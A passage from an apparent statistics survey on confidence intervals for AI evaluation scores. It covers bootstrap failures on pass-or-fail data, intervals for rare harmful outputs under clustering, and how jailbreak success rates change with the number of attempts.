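The percentile bootstrap's miss rate can change sharply with a small change in the true rate. If two harmful outputs occur, the 95th percentile of the resampled counts is 5, so the upper bound is exactly 1.0%. If the true rate is 1%, this bound just covers it, and the method misses in only 4.0% of experiments. If the true rate is 1.01%, the bound is too low, and the method misses in 11.9% of experiments.

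The studentized bootstrap, the best method for skewed continuous scores, fails here. When a test finds two harmful outputs, 13% of resamples contain none. Those resamples have a standard error of zero, so their studentized error is minus infinity. Because they make up more than 5% of the resamples, the upper bound is infinite. Dropping them gives a bound of 0.68%, which is even lower than the normal bound.

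These failures are much milder at ordinary pass rates. For a model that passes 80% of 2,000 independent trials, skewness changes the miss rate of a one-sided 95% bound by about 0.4 percentage points, and rounding changes it by at most 0.3 points.

The central limit theorem doesn't need Cramér's condition, so first-order results still hold for pass-or-fail scores. Clustered standard errors and block bootstraps estimate the right width under their usual assumptions, and coverage approaches 95% as the number of trials or clusters grows at a fixed pass rate. However, the proof that studentizing reduces the error of a one-sided bound below the order of $1/\sqrt n$ no longer applies. Correcting for skewness can still help because it removes the part of the error that persists across sample sizes, but it doesn't remove the jumps.

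### Combining scores with different steps

Some scores built from pass-or-fail trials vary more smoothly than a single pass rate. Quarantine inspections, in which officers check some shipping containers and then recheck a subsample, prompted Decrouez and Hall to study sums and differences of averages from independent samples.

Suppose one model attempts 100 prompts and another attempts 100 different ones, with pass rates of 40% and 60%. The difference between their scores is always a whole number of percentage points, and the most likely value has a probability of nearly 6%. If the second model attempts 141 prompts instead, the first score is a multiple of 1/100 and the second is a multiple of 1/141. Their difference can then take thousands of values, and the most likely one has a probability of about 0.6%.

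Decrouez and Hall prove that the rounding error becomes smaller than the skewness error if the ratio of the sample sizes approaches an irrational number, or approaches a rational one slowly enough. The rounding error does not become smaller than the skewness error if the ratio is a fixed rational number, such as 1 or 2, and the scores have the same starting point. For most irrational ratios, including $\sqrt2$, the bootstrap is almost as accurate as it is with continuous data. In their simulations with 10 to 80 trials in the first sample, coverage oscillated much less at ratios such as $\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt5$ than with equal sample sizes.

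This is useful for composite benchmarks. If a composite score gives equal weight to the pass rates on test suites of different sizes, the suites contribute steps of different sizes. Pooling all the trials into one pass rate makes the steps equal again, because every trial then has the same weight. The steps are also equal if the suites are all the same size, so weighting the suites equally doesn't help in that case.

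The result is a poor reason to avoid pairing. When two models answer the same prompts, each difference in score is −1, 0 or 1, so the average difference still falls on a lattice. But pairing can halve the variance, which usually matters more than a smoother distribution.

The mean completion time of successful runs is another weighted average. It is the total time of those runs divided by their number, which is a pass-or-fail count, so the standard theorem does not apply. Cauvin proves that this average still has an Edgeworth expansion if the times are continuous. The proof assumes independent runs and divides by the true standard deviation, so it does not cover the studentized bootstrap.

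### Smoothing by adding noise

Logistic regression models the probability of a pass as a function of other variables, such as a task's difficulty. Das and Das (2020), in *On Second order correctness of Bootstrap in Logistic Regression*, prove that studentizing alone can fail to make the bootstrap second-order accurate for such a model. In their counterexample, the explanatory variable takes whole-number values. With probability approaching 1 as $n$ grows, the probability that the bootstrap assigns to some interval is wrong by at least a constant divided by $\sqrt n$.

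Das and Das add a small amount of normally distributed noise to the studentized estimate and, independently, to each of its bootstrap copies. The noise has to be large enough to fill the gaps between possible values but small enough to leave the variance almost unchanged. The smoothed statistics have ordinary Edgeworth expansions, and Das and Das prove that the bootstrap is then second-order accurate for independent observations.

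By the same arithmetic, a pass rate would need little noise. In the 500-trial example, noise with a standard deviation of half an event would remove almost all of the oscillation and increase the standard error by about 2.5%. But two analysts using the same data and method would report different bounds, and the noise would not address the small number of events.

An evaluator can sometimes record a continuous score instead of a pass-or-fail one. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single sampled token, the probability it gives to the correct option has the same expected value as the pass-or-fail score, without the randomness from sampling the token. Such a substitute is rarely available for long agent runs.

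### Dependent pass-or-fail series

Several theorems describe the number of passes in a dependent series of trials. Fernando and Liverani give an expansion for the probability of each possible count for many stationary Markov chains (processes in which the next state depends only on the current one). Dolgopyat and Hafouta (2022), in *Generalized Edgeworth expansions for integer-valued additive functionals of uniformly elliptic Markov chains*, add wave-like terms to the expansion to allow the chain's behaviour to change over time.

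One of their examples shows why these terms are necessary. In evaluation terms, suppose every task but one earns 0 or 2 points, and the model has an even chance of passing each. The remaining task earns 0 or 1 point. The total is odd only when the model passes that task, however many others there are. If it passes that task 90% of the time, 90% of totals are odd, which no smooth curve can describe. The standard expansion holds only if the model passes that task exactly half the time.

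These theorems describe the count when the process is known. A confidence interval also requires an estimate of the long-run variance, and a second-order bootstrap would have to reproduce both the skewness and the jumps in the count's distribution. *Local Limit Theorems and Edgeworth Expansions for some classes of inhomogeneous Markov chains* (2026) extends the standard expansions to more kinds of dependent processes, but its first-order result is for non-lattice sums.

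Work on bootstraps for binary series has had other goals. In *On Statistical Inference for High-Dimensional Binary Time Series*, Dai and Zhang (2025) use a model in which each new outcome copies an earlier one, reverses it, or is a fresh draw. Their "second-order wild bootstrap" gives intervals for the coefficients that describe this dependence, not for an average score. They present their theory as a normal approximation and a proof that the bootstrap is valid, not as a faster rate for coverage error, despite the term "second-order" in the name.

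A simple version of their model shows how dependence can worsen an interval's shape as well as its width. Suppose each of 500 trials still has a 1% chance overall of producing a harmful output, but repeats the previous outcome with probability 0.5 and is otherwise a fresh draw. The lag-1 autocorrelation is then 0.5, and harmful outputs come in streaks that average about two. The naive 95% upper bound falls below the true rate in 30% of experiments. Multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt3$, the correct factor for this dependence, reduces that to 18%, still far above 5%. Because there are so few separate streaks, 8% of runs contain no harmful output, compared with 0.7% when trials are independent.

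Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025), in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, estimate the probability that the next observation falls in a chosen set, given the current one. For an agent, this could be the probability that it fails again right after a failure. Their normal and bootstrap intervals are designed to be first-order valid, meaning that coverage approaches the stated level as the series gets longer. No theorem in this literature appears to establish second-order accuracy for a bootstrap interval around the average of a dependent pass-or-fail series.

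## Rare harmful outcomes

Safety evaluations often look for rare outcomes. A well-defended model might comply with one harmful request in a hundred, or one in a hundred thousand. Attack success rates can be just as low. An attack success rate is the share of attempts on which a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) produces the harmful output. At such rates, an interval's accuracy depends on how many harmful outputs the run contains or, if answers to the same prompt are alike, on how many prompts produced any, so a run of several thousand trials can still amount to a very small sample.

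### Skewness at low rates

A pass-or-fail score with rate $p$ has skewness $(1-2p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is close to $1/\sqrt p$ when $p$ is small. The skewness is about 10 at a rate of 1% and 32 at 0.1%, compared with 2 for exponentially distributed costs. The error of the normal interval depends on the skewness divided by $\sqrt n$, which is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of harmful outputs in $n$ trials. Skewness therefore affects the interval about equally with 1,000 trials at a rate of 1% and 100,000 trials at 0.01%, since the expected number of harmful outputs is 10 in both cases.

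An evaluation needs about 490 expected harmful outputs to keep a normal 95% upper bound from falling below the true rate in more than 5.5% of experiments, according to the leading term of the Edgeworth expansion. This requires about 49,000 independent trials if the true rate is 1%, and 490,000 if it is 0.1%.

When each prompt has several answers, the relevant skewness is in the prompts' average scores. Suppose two runs each have 100 prompts with ten answers per prompt, and 20 of the 1,000 answers in each run are harmful. In the first run, 20 prompts produced one harmful answer each, while in the second, two prompts produced ten each. Both scores are 2%, but the clustered standard error is 0.4 points in the first run and 1.4 points in the second. The second run's normal interval, which rests on only two prompts with harmful answers, extends from −0.7% to 4.7%.

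Simulations that average over all pass rates can hide this problem. Bowyer and colleagues found 92.5% coverage with 100 independent questions, but only about 2% of the true rates in their experiment were below 1% or above 99%. With 100 questions and a true rate of 1%, coverage is 63%. Most of the misses come from the 37% of runs in which no harmful output occurs and the interval has zero width.

### Runs without a harmful output

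If a run produces no harmful outputs, the bootstrap interval for the rate of harmful outputs is 0 to 0, whether the evaluator resamples trials, prompts or blocks. A perfect score likewise gives an interval of zero width. Moon (2026) points out in *The Price of Thinking* that the bootstrap redistributes the observed clusters but cannot create an event that none of them contains. Moon therefore does not treat a zero-width interval as an informative upper bound.

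Zero-width bootstrap intervals still appear in papers. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) computes 95% intervals by resampling requests. For one of its ten setups, it reports a leak rate of .000 with an interval from .000 to .000. The true leak rate may well be above zero, but the interval doesn't show how far above.

The binomial distribution does give an upper bound. The probability of seeing no harmful output in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability equals 5%:

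$$p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

For 1,000 independent trials, the bound is 0.30%. If the 1,000 trials come from running 100 prompts ten times each, and each prompt gives the same outcome every time, the run contains only 100 independent observations and the bound is 2.95%.

Most evaluations fall between these extremes, but the intraclass correlation alone does not determine where. If the correlation is 0.3, the effective sample size is 270, and the formula gives a bound of 1.10%. The correct bound is 0.69% if the prompts' harm rates follow a beta distribution with this correlation, and 0.93% if a few prompts each produce harm in about 30% of answers and the rest never do. The probability of a run without harm depends on the whole distribution of rates across prompts, while the correlation describes only their variance.

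A run without harmful outputs also provides almost no information about this distribution. Without evidence from elsewhere, the safest bound counts each prompt once.

The bounds above are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its upper end is 3.6% for 100 prompts without harm. The same calculation works for perfect scores. Moon ran Claude Fable 5 once on each of 30 competition maths problems, and it solved all of them. The exact 95% interval for its accuracy is 88.4% to 100%.

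### One harmful prompt in a hundred

When only one prompt produces harm, the bootstrap interval has some width but is still too narrow. Suppose an evaluator samples ten answers to each of 100 prompts. One prompt produces harm all ten times and the others never do, so the score is 1%.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Exact, treating 1,000 trials as independent | 0.48% to 1.83% |
| Normal, with the clustered standard error | −0.95% to 2.95% |
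| Percentile, resampling whole prompts | 0% to 3% |
| Exact, on 100 prompts | 0.03% to 5.4% |

When one of 100 prompts is harmful, that prompt is missing from 37% of the cluster bootstrap's resamples and appears more than three times in only 1.8%, so the 95% interval ends at 3%. That interval describes how much the score would vary if the true rate were 1%. The upper limit should be the highest true rate that could plausibly have produced so few harmful prompts. That rate is about 5.4%, at which a test of 100 prompts would contain at most one harmful prompt 2.5% of the time.

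The difference affects coverage. If 4% of all such prompts are fully harmful, 8.7% of tests with 100 prompts will include at most one of them, and in those tests the bootstrap interval always falls below the true rate. A 95% interval should fall below the true rate only 2.5% of the time.

Comparisons between models have a similar problem. Suppose a safety patch stops the harmful output on four of 100 prompts and causes none on the others. Only 1.7% of bootstrap resamples leave out all four changed prompts. This is less than the 2.5% in each tail, so the 95% percentile interval for the difference excludes zero. But if the patch had no real effect, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight, so McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.125. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six changes in one direction.

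*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) calls the percentile bootstrap's bound at zero an artefact when all the changes are in the same direction. In such cases, it generally reports another interval alongside exact tests.

### Wilson and exact intervals

The normal interval collapses because it estimates the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval avoids this by using the standard error that each candidate rate $p$ would imply. It contains every $p$ for which $\hat p$ and $p$ differ by at most $z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Solving for $p$ gives

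$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If no prompt produces harmful output, the interval runs from 0 to $z^2/(n+z^2)$, which is 3.7% for 100 prompts. If one prompt in 100 produces harmful output, the interval runs from 0.18% to 5.4%.

The exact interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, comes directly from the binomial distribution. If $k$ of $n$ trials are harmful, its upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower end is the rate at which $k$ or more would. Both ends are quantiles of beta distributions:

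$$p_L=B(0.025;\,k,\,n-k+1),\qquad p_U=B(0.975;\,k+1,\,n-k),$$

where $B(q;a,b)$ is the $q$ quantile of the Beta$(a,b)$ distribution. If $k=0$, the lower end is 0, and if $k=n$, the upper end is 1.

In the earlier example of 500 independent trials with a true rate of 1%, the normal 95% upper bound falls below the true rate in 12.3% of experiments. The one-sided Wilson and exact bounds do so only when zero or one harmful output occurs, which happens in 4.0% of experiments.

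The exact interval has at least 95% coverage at every true rate, so at most rates its coverage is higher and the interval is wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals. For a safety threshold, the guarantee may justify the extra width. With no harmful outputs, the one-sided Wilson bound is about $2.7/n$ instead of $3/n$. If the true rate is $2.8/n$, about 6% of runs have no harmful outputs, and in each of those runs the Wilson bound is below the true rate.

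Correcting the normal bound for skewness raises it, but it is still too low when no harmful outputs are observed. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) describes methods that make this correction with an Edgeworth expansion. For a rare event, the leading correction adds $(2z^2+1)/6$ events to the upper bound, or 1.07 events for a one-sided 95% bound. With two harmful outputs in 500 trials, the bound rises from 4.3 to 5.4 events, compared with 6.3 for the exact bound. With no harmful outputs, the corrected bound is 1.07 events, about a third of the exact bound.

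### Effective sample sizes

Wilson and exact intervals have a better shape than the normal interval at low rates, but in their basic form they assume independent trials. Survey statisticians adapt them to clustered data by replacing the number of trials with an effective sample size. For $n$ trials in $G$ clusters of $m$, Anglin uses

$$n^*=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}\Big(\frac{1.96}{t_{G-1}}\Big)^2,$$

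where $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation and $t_{G-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. The second factor allows for having few clusters. With 20 prompts, it reduces the effective sample size by 12%.

The evaluator then uses $n^*$ in place of $n$ in the Wilson formula, as in *A note on Wilson coverage intervals for proportions estimated from complex samples*. For the exact interval, the evaluator also replaces the count $k$ with $n^*\hat p$, which need not be a whole number because the beta quantiles are defined for fractional values too. *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts* (Korn and Graubard, 1998) proposed a modification of this kind for survey data.

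Suppose ten of 1,000 trials are harmful, with ten trials for each of 100 prompts and an intraclass correlation of 0.3. The effective sample size is then 264, and the Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 3.1%. Treating the trials as independent would give 0.5% to 1.8%.

This works well if the evaluator knows the correlation, but a run with few harmful outputs provides a very poor estimate of it. Let $k_c$ be the number of harmful outputs from prompt $c$. When harm is rare, the clustered variance is about $\sum k_c^2/n^2$ and the naive variance is about $\sum k_c/n^2$, so the estimated design effect is approximately

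$$\frac{\sum_c k_c^2}{\sum_c k_c}.$$

With one harmful output, this value is always 1, however strongly answers to the same prompt are correlated. With two harmful outputs, it is 2 if both came from the same prompt and 1 if they came from different prompts.

Additional harmful outputs add little information if they all come from one prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 is vulnerable and produces harm in 30% of its answers. With ten answers per prompt, the true design effect is about 3.7. If the test includes exactly one vulnerable prompt, the estimated design effect is the number of harmful outputs from that prompt. In 12% of such tests the estimate is 1, and in 15% it is at least 5.

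If no outputs are harmful, the formula divides zero by zero. Some statistical software then sets the effective sample size to the full number of trials. In the example with ten identical outcomes per prompt, this gives a bound of 0.30% instead of 2.95%.

An estimated design effect below 1 also needs an explanation before an evaluator relies on it. *Accessed, never disclosed* (2026), a study of medical AI agents' access to patient data, reports design effects of 0.28 to 0.88 for some of its measures. All 100 patients went through the same full set of conditions, which made their averages unusually similar and explains the low values. Without such an explanation, the effective sample size should not exceed the number of trials.

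Evaluators can sometimes estimate the correlation from similar trials in which harm is more common, such as the same prompts given to a model with weaker safeguards. The correlation may differ between models, so trying several values is worthwhile.

Using the number of prompts as the sample size, instead of the number of trials, is simpler and usually conservative. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* calculates a Wilson interval this way for one measurement with 670 answers to 52 prompts, because the individual judgments needed for a cluster bootstrap were no longer available. If none of the answers had been harmful, the upper end of the interval would have been 6.9% with a sample size of 52, compared with 0.6% with a sample size of 670.

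*The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of how randomness affects jailbreak results, treats 1,000 prompts run with five seeds each as 5,000 separate trials. It uses the Wilson interval because the normal interval is unreliable near 0% and 100%. This improves the interval's shape but doesn't widen it to account for dependence between runs of the same prompt. At a success rate of 1%, the interval is 0.76% to 1.32%. If all five seeds always gave the same result, the effective sample size would be 1,000, and the interval should be 0.54% to 1.83%.

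### Beta-binomial intervals

A Bayesian interval can average over possible values of the correlation between trials instead of relying on one poor estimate. For independent trials and a uniform prior on the rate, the posterior after $k$ harmful outputs in $n$ trials is Beta$(1+k,\,1+n-k)$. With no harmful outputs in 100 trials, its 95th percentile is 2.9%, close to the exact bound.

For clustered trials, the hierarchical model of Bowyer and colleagues described earlier is a beta-binomial model, with mean harm rate $\theta$ and concentration $d$. The probability of $k_c$ harmful outputs in $m$ answers to one prompt is

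$$\binom{m}{k_c}\frac{\mathrm{B}\big(k_c+d\theta,\;m-k_c+d(1-\theta)\big)}{\mathrm{B}\big(d\theta,\;d(1-\theta)\big)},$$

where $\mathrm{B}$ is the beta function. Multiplying these probabilities over all prompts gives the likelihood of each pair of $\theta$ and $d$.

When 100 prompts with ten answers each produce no harmful outputs, Bowyer and colleagues' priors give a 95% upper bound of about 1.8% on $\theta$. Fixing the correlation at 0.3 would lower the bound to 0.69%. Most of this difference comes from the prior, because data without harmful outputs barely constrain the correlation. The Bayesian bound is still more realistic than one that assumes independence, but the analyst should report it for several priors.

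### The pseudo-count bootstrap

Some scores, such as a safety monitor's F1 score, have no simple binomial formula. F1 combines recall (the share of harmful outputs the monitor catches) and precision (the share of its alarms that are correct). For such scores, Anglin proposes adding artificial observations before resampling.

1. Add one pass and one fail to the $n$ observed trials.
2. Draw $n+2$ trials from this enlarged data set at random, with replacement.
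3. Compute the score, repeat many times, and take the middle 95% as usual.

For F1, the method adds one case of each kind: a true positive, a false positive, a true negative and a false negative.

Suppose 100 independent trials produce no harmful outputs, and we add one artificial harmful output and one artificial harmless output before resampling. The harmful output appears at most three times in 98% of the resamples, so the 95% interval runs from 0 to 3/102, or 2.9%. This is shorter than the two-sided exact interval, which ends at 3.6%, but much better than the interval from 0 to 0 that the bootstrap gives without the artificial outputs.

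Anglin's version for clustered data adds one artificial cluster containing one pass and one fail, then resamples whole clusters. This can fail badly when the real clusters are large and contain no harmful outputs. With 100 prompts and ten answers each, the artificial cluster appears at most three times in 98% of resamples. Three copies add three harmful outputs to nearly 1,000 trials, so the upper end of the interval is 0.30%. This is the same bound as for 1,000 independent trials, and it would not change even if all ten answers to each prompt were always identical.

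A more cautious version would add two full-sized artificial prompts, one with only harmful answers and the other with only harmless ones. This raises the upper end of the interval to 2.9% because a resample then treats each prompt as one observation. The interval would be too wide if answers to the same prompt were nearly independent.

### Simulated coverage

In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with independent questions, coverage was too low for normal and bootstrap intervals and about right for Wilson and Bayesian intervals. On real data from an agent benchmark with 20 questions and a maths competition with 15, some models' normal intervals had zero width or extended below 0% or above 100%.

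Anglin simulated testing classifiers with true accuracies between 50% and 95% on 10 to 250 independent texts. Estimating an accuracy of 95% poses the same statistical problems as estimating a harm rate of 5%.

| Texts | Normal interval's coverage | Percentile bootstrap's coverage | Probability of a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 38% | 60% |
| 20 | 66% | 66% | 36% |

The last column is a direct calculation for an accuracy of 95%. Both intervals have zero width after a perfect score, which accounts for nearly all the missing coverage. BCa intervals did better but were still unreliable at this accuracy with fewer than 75 texts. Coverage never fell below 89% for Wilson intervals and stayed above 92.5% for Agresti-Coull intervals, which add two passes and two fails before applying the normal formula.

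The pseudo-count bootstrap had acceptable coverage at every sample size, but only when it added one observation of each kind. Adding two overcorrected, and coverage sometimes fell to 25% at high accuracies with fewer than 50 texts.

The percentile bootstrap also had too little coverage for F1. Coverage rarely reached 90% when the sample had 30 to 100 texts and 10% of texts belonged to the category of interest, which is only about three to ten texts. For a monitor's recall, the relevant sample size is likewise the number of harmful outputs, not the number of outputs it checked.

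For nested data, Anglin simulated 5 to 50 people who each wrote several texts. The classifier's accuracy varied between people with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 10 points, for an intraclass correlation of about 0.11. When people wrote about 30 texts each, an Agresti-Coull interval that ignored the nesting had only about 65% coverage. With 20 people, the corrected methods compared as follows:

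| Method | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Agresti-Coull with the effective sample size | 93.0% |
| Agresti-Coull with the effective sample size and t quantile | 94.7% |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap, resampling people | 91.7% |
| Pseudo-count bootstrap, resampling people and then their texts | 94.7% |

Without pseudo-counts, the cluster bootstrap had less than 90% coverage when there were fewer than 20 people. With about three texts per person, both the adjusted formulas and the pseudo-count cluster bootstrap had close to 95% coverage. Ignoring the nesting mattered less with such small clusters, but the ordinary bootstrap, which ignores it, averaged only about 92% coverage even with pseudo-counts. Anglin recommends the adjusted formulas for larger clusters, and the pseudo-count bootstrap for small clusters or scores without a formula.

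These results support using the effective sample size and t quantile together, but they do not cover rare events within large clusters. Twenty people with 30 texts each give about 60 classification errors, enough to estimate the correlation reasonably well. The intervals could perform very differently on a safety test with two or three harmful outputs. Anglin also used only one average accuracy and one correlation in the nested simulations.

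An evaluator can run a more relevant simulation without any further model calls, as *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* did when it simulated the cluster bootstrap with its own cluster sizes, such as 110 cases from 56 problems. A safety evaluator could do the same with the true rate set just above the threshold that matters, and count how often the upper bound falls below that threshold.

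### Prompts that resemble one another

Counting each prompt once still overstates the evidence if the prompts are similar. Writers of jailbreak tests often build many prompts around one known vulnerability. Llewellyn and colleagues correct for this in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* with a Bayesian model that groups similar prompts. The model treats the number of groups as unknown and assumes all prompts in a group have the same success rate. Each group's rate has a uniform prior, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the groups' rates.

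Researchers tested the model on four attacks from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. Each attack had 36 to 64 prompts, which they ran 25 times on two small language models. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

However, Llewellyn and colleagues' corrected intervals were narrower than normal intervals that treated the prompts as independent. For one attack, designed to make a model output raw terminal control codes, the normal interval was 22% to 40% and the corrected one was 24% to 28%. Correcting for dependence usually widens an interval. The corrected interval reflects uncertainty about the rates and number of the groups in the test, but not the variation from drawing new groups of prompts. It therefore does not support a claim about other vulnerabilities.

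The uniform priors can also distort low rates. When the model treated each prompt as its own group, it raised the estimated success rate of one attack from 4% to 7%. A prompt with no successes in 25 attempts gets an estimated rate of 1/27, or 3.7%. If all 64 prompts had no successes, this version would give an interval of about 2.8% to 4.6%, which excludes zero. Grouping similar prompts reduced the distortion, giving estimates of 5% for the same attack. Llewellyn and colleagues chose only attacks that sometimes succeeded, so they did not test the model on data with no successes.

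### Judges and attack settings

None of these intervals accounts for mistakes by the judge that labels outputs as harmful, and even a small error rate matters when harmful outputs are rare. If 0.1% of outputs are harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is about 1.1%. If the judge detects only half of the harmful outputs, the upper bound after a run with no flagged outputs should be about $6/n$ instead of $3/n$.

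*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found much larger effects. One attack's measured success rate was 100% under a check for refusal phrases alone, but 50% when a language model judged the answers. Success rates also depend on the attack's settings, such as the number of conversation rounds. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, recommend reporting how success varies across settings. An interval computed with one judge and one setting does not account for the error from either choice.

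### Rates too low to sample directly

Very low rates of harm can matter when a model has many users. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the example of a model with a one-in-a-million chance of harm per query. At a million queries a day, it would produce one harmful output a day on average. To get a 95% upper bound of one in a million from direct sampling, an evaluator would need about three million independent trials with no harmful output.

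Estimating such a rate takes even more trials than bounding it. For a relative standard error of $r$, direct sampling needs about $1/(pr^2)$ independent trials. At a rate of one in 100,000, that is 400,000 trials for a relative standard error of 50% and ten million for 10%.

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing outputs from an altered model that fails more often. It then gives each output a weight $w_i$, the probability of that output under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If $h_i$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $N$ outputs is

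$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_ih_i.$$

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, partly reverse the effect of safety training to make failures common enough to measure. They then use importance sampling, or extrapolate from how the failure rate changes with the strength of the reversal. With up to about 1,000 labelled outputs, plus a scan that needed no labels, they estimated failure rates down to about one in 100,000.

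Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and periodically shift the sampling budget towards partly written answers that seem more likely to become harmful. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies the conditional probabilities of reaching successive levels of a score. For example, five steps with a probability of 10% each give an overall probability of one in 100,000.

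These methods make failures more common in the sample, but a bootstrap still cannot account for failures missing from that sample. If a model can fail in two ways and the altered model almost never produces one of them, the estimate will probably leave out that failure, and so will every resample. A few outputs with very large weights can also dominate the estimate and make it highly skewed. When a method copies partly written answers, as Liu and colleagues' does, the finished answers that share a beginning are dependent, so the safest unit to resample is an independent repetition of the whole procedure.

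Measuring one prompt's failure rate more precisely also does not reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) tested algorithms that choose which prompts to sample again. On two agent benchmarks, one of them needed 43–44% fewer answers than sampling every prompt equally. On the jailbreak test JailbreakBench, the algorithms had little advantage because refusal behaviour was the same for nearly all prompts. When behaviour varies this little, an evaluator making a claim about jailbreaks in general would usually learn more from new kinds of prompts than from more answers to the old ones.

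## Attack success over repeated attempts

An average over trials estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. Attackers can usually try again, so many jailbreak evaluations instead report the share of prompts on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. In maths and programming tests, the same measure is called pass@k. Unlike an average over trials, it comes out too low when a bootstrap redraws the attempts on each prompt.

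### Easily broken prompts and the rare tail

Suppose each attempt on prompt $i$ succeeds independently with probability $p_i$. All $k$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so for $G$ prompts the score is

$$S_k=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big].$$

A prompt with a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt has about a 60% chance of breaking at least once in 90 attempts, as *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* points out. As $k$ grows, the score depends less on the prompts that break easily and more on those that rarely break. In the following example, 2% of prompts break on half of all attempts, 20% break on one attempt in 500, and the rest never break.

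| Attempts per prompt | Score from easily broken prompts | Score from rarely broken prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.04% | 1.04% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 17.3% | 19.3% |

The average success rate per attempt is therefore not enough to calculate $S_k$. Putting the average of 1.04% into $1-(1-p)^{100}$ gives 65%, but the true value is 5.6%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from varying a model's sampling settings. The average rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts still rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

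The ranking of models can also change with the number of attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tested several models on 313 harmful queries, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers to each query. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 answers per query. After 10,000, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the queries and Qwen to 63.9%.

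### Comparing different numbers of attempts

Attack success rates measured with different numbers of attempts $k$ estimate different quantities, so even exact confidence intervals would not make them comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score came from the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each prompt, and the second from a single response. With 392 attempts, a prompt that has a 1% chance of success per attempt will succeed at least once 98% of the time.

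The baseline also needs the same number of attempts as the jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each unmodified prompt from another study, 83% of the prompts produced at least one success. The best jailbreak in that study scored 88% with about as many responses, although under a different judge.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack had a success rate 32 percentage points higher than another's when it could generate up to 25 responses per prompt and the other only one. When both were limited to five, the first attack's rate was 50 points lower. Its search method also changed, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

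Under some definitions of success, more repeats lower the reported rate. *The Great Pretender*, for example, sets a stricter threshold for success as the number of repeat evaluations rises. A report therefore needs to state both the number of attempts and the rule for combining them.

Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, it will flag at least one of 100 responses for about 63% of the prompts that never produce harm. A judge that is accurate enough to score single responses may therefore be too inaccurate for a best-of-100 score.

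### Estimating the score without bias

Suppose the evaluator makes $m$ attempts on a prompt, with $m\ge k$, and $c$ of them succeed. Chen and colleagues proposed this estimate in 2021 for tests of code generation:

$$\hat q=1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. Each group is a fair sample of $k$ attempts, so it contains no success with probability $(1-p)^k$, and the fraction is an unbiased estimate of that probability. The estimated score, $\hat S_k$, is the average of $\hat q$ over prompts.

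Plugging $c/m$ into the definition instead gives $1-(1-c/m)^k$, which is too low on average. Because $(1-x)^k$ is a convex function, random errors in $c/m$ raise the average of $(1-c/m)^k$ and so lower the average of the estimate. With a success probability of $p=0.05$ per attempt and $m=k=10$, the true probability of at least one success is 40%, but the plug-in estimate averages 28%. If exactly one of the ten attempts succeeds, the unbiased estimate is 100% and the plug-in estimate is 65%.

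An estimate of 100% from one success in ten looks extreme, and for a single prompt it is very noisy. When $k=m$, the unbiased estimate can only be 0 or 1. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the estimate's variance is then $(1-p)^m-(1-p)^{2m}$, compared with $p(1-p)/m$ at $k=1$. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.49 at $k=10$ and 0.07 at $k=1$. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise but not the bias of the plug-in estimate.

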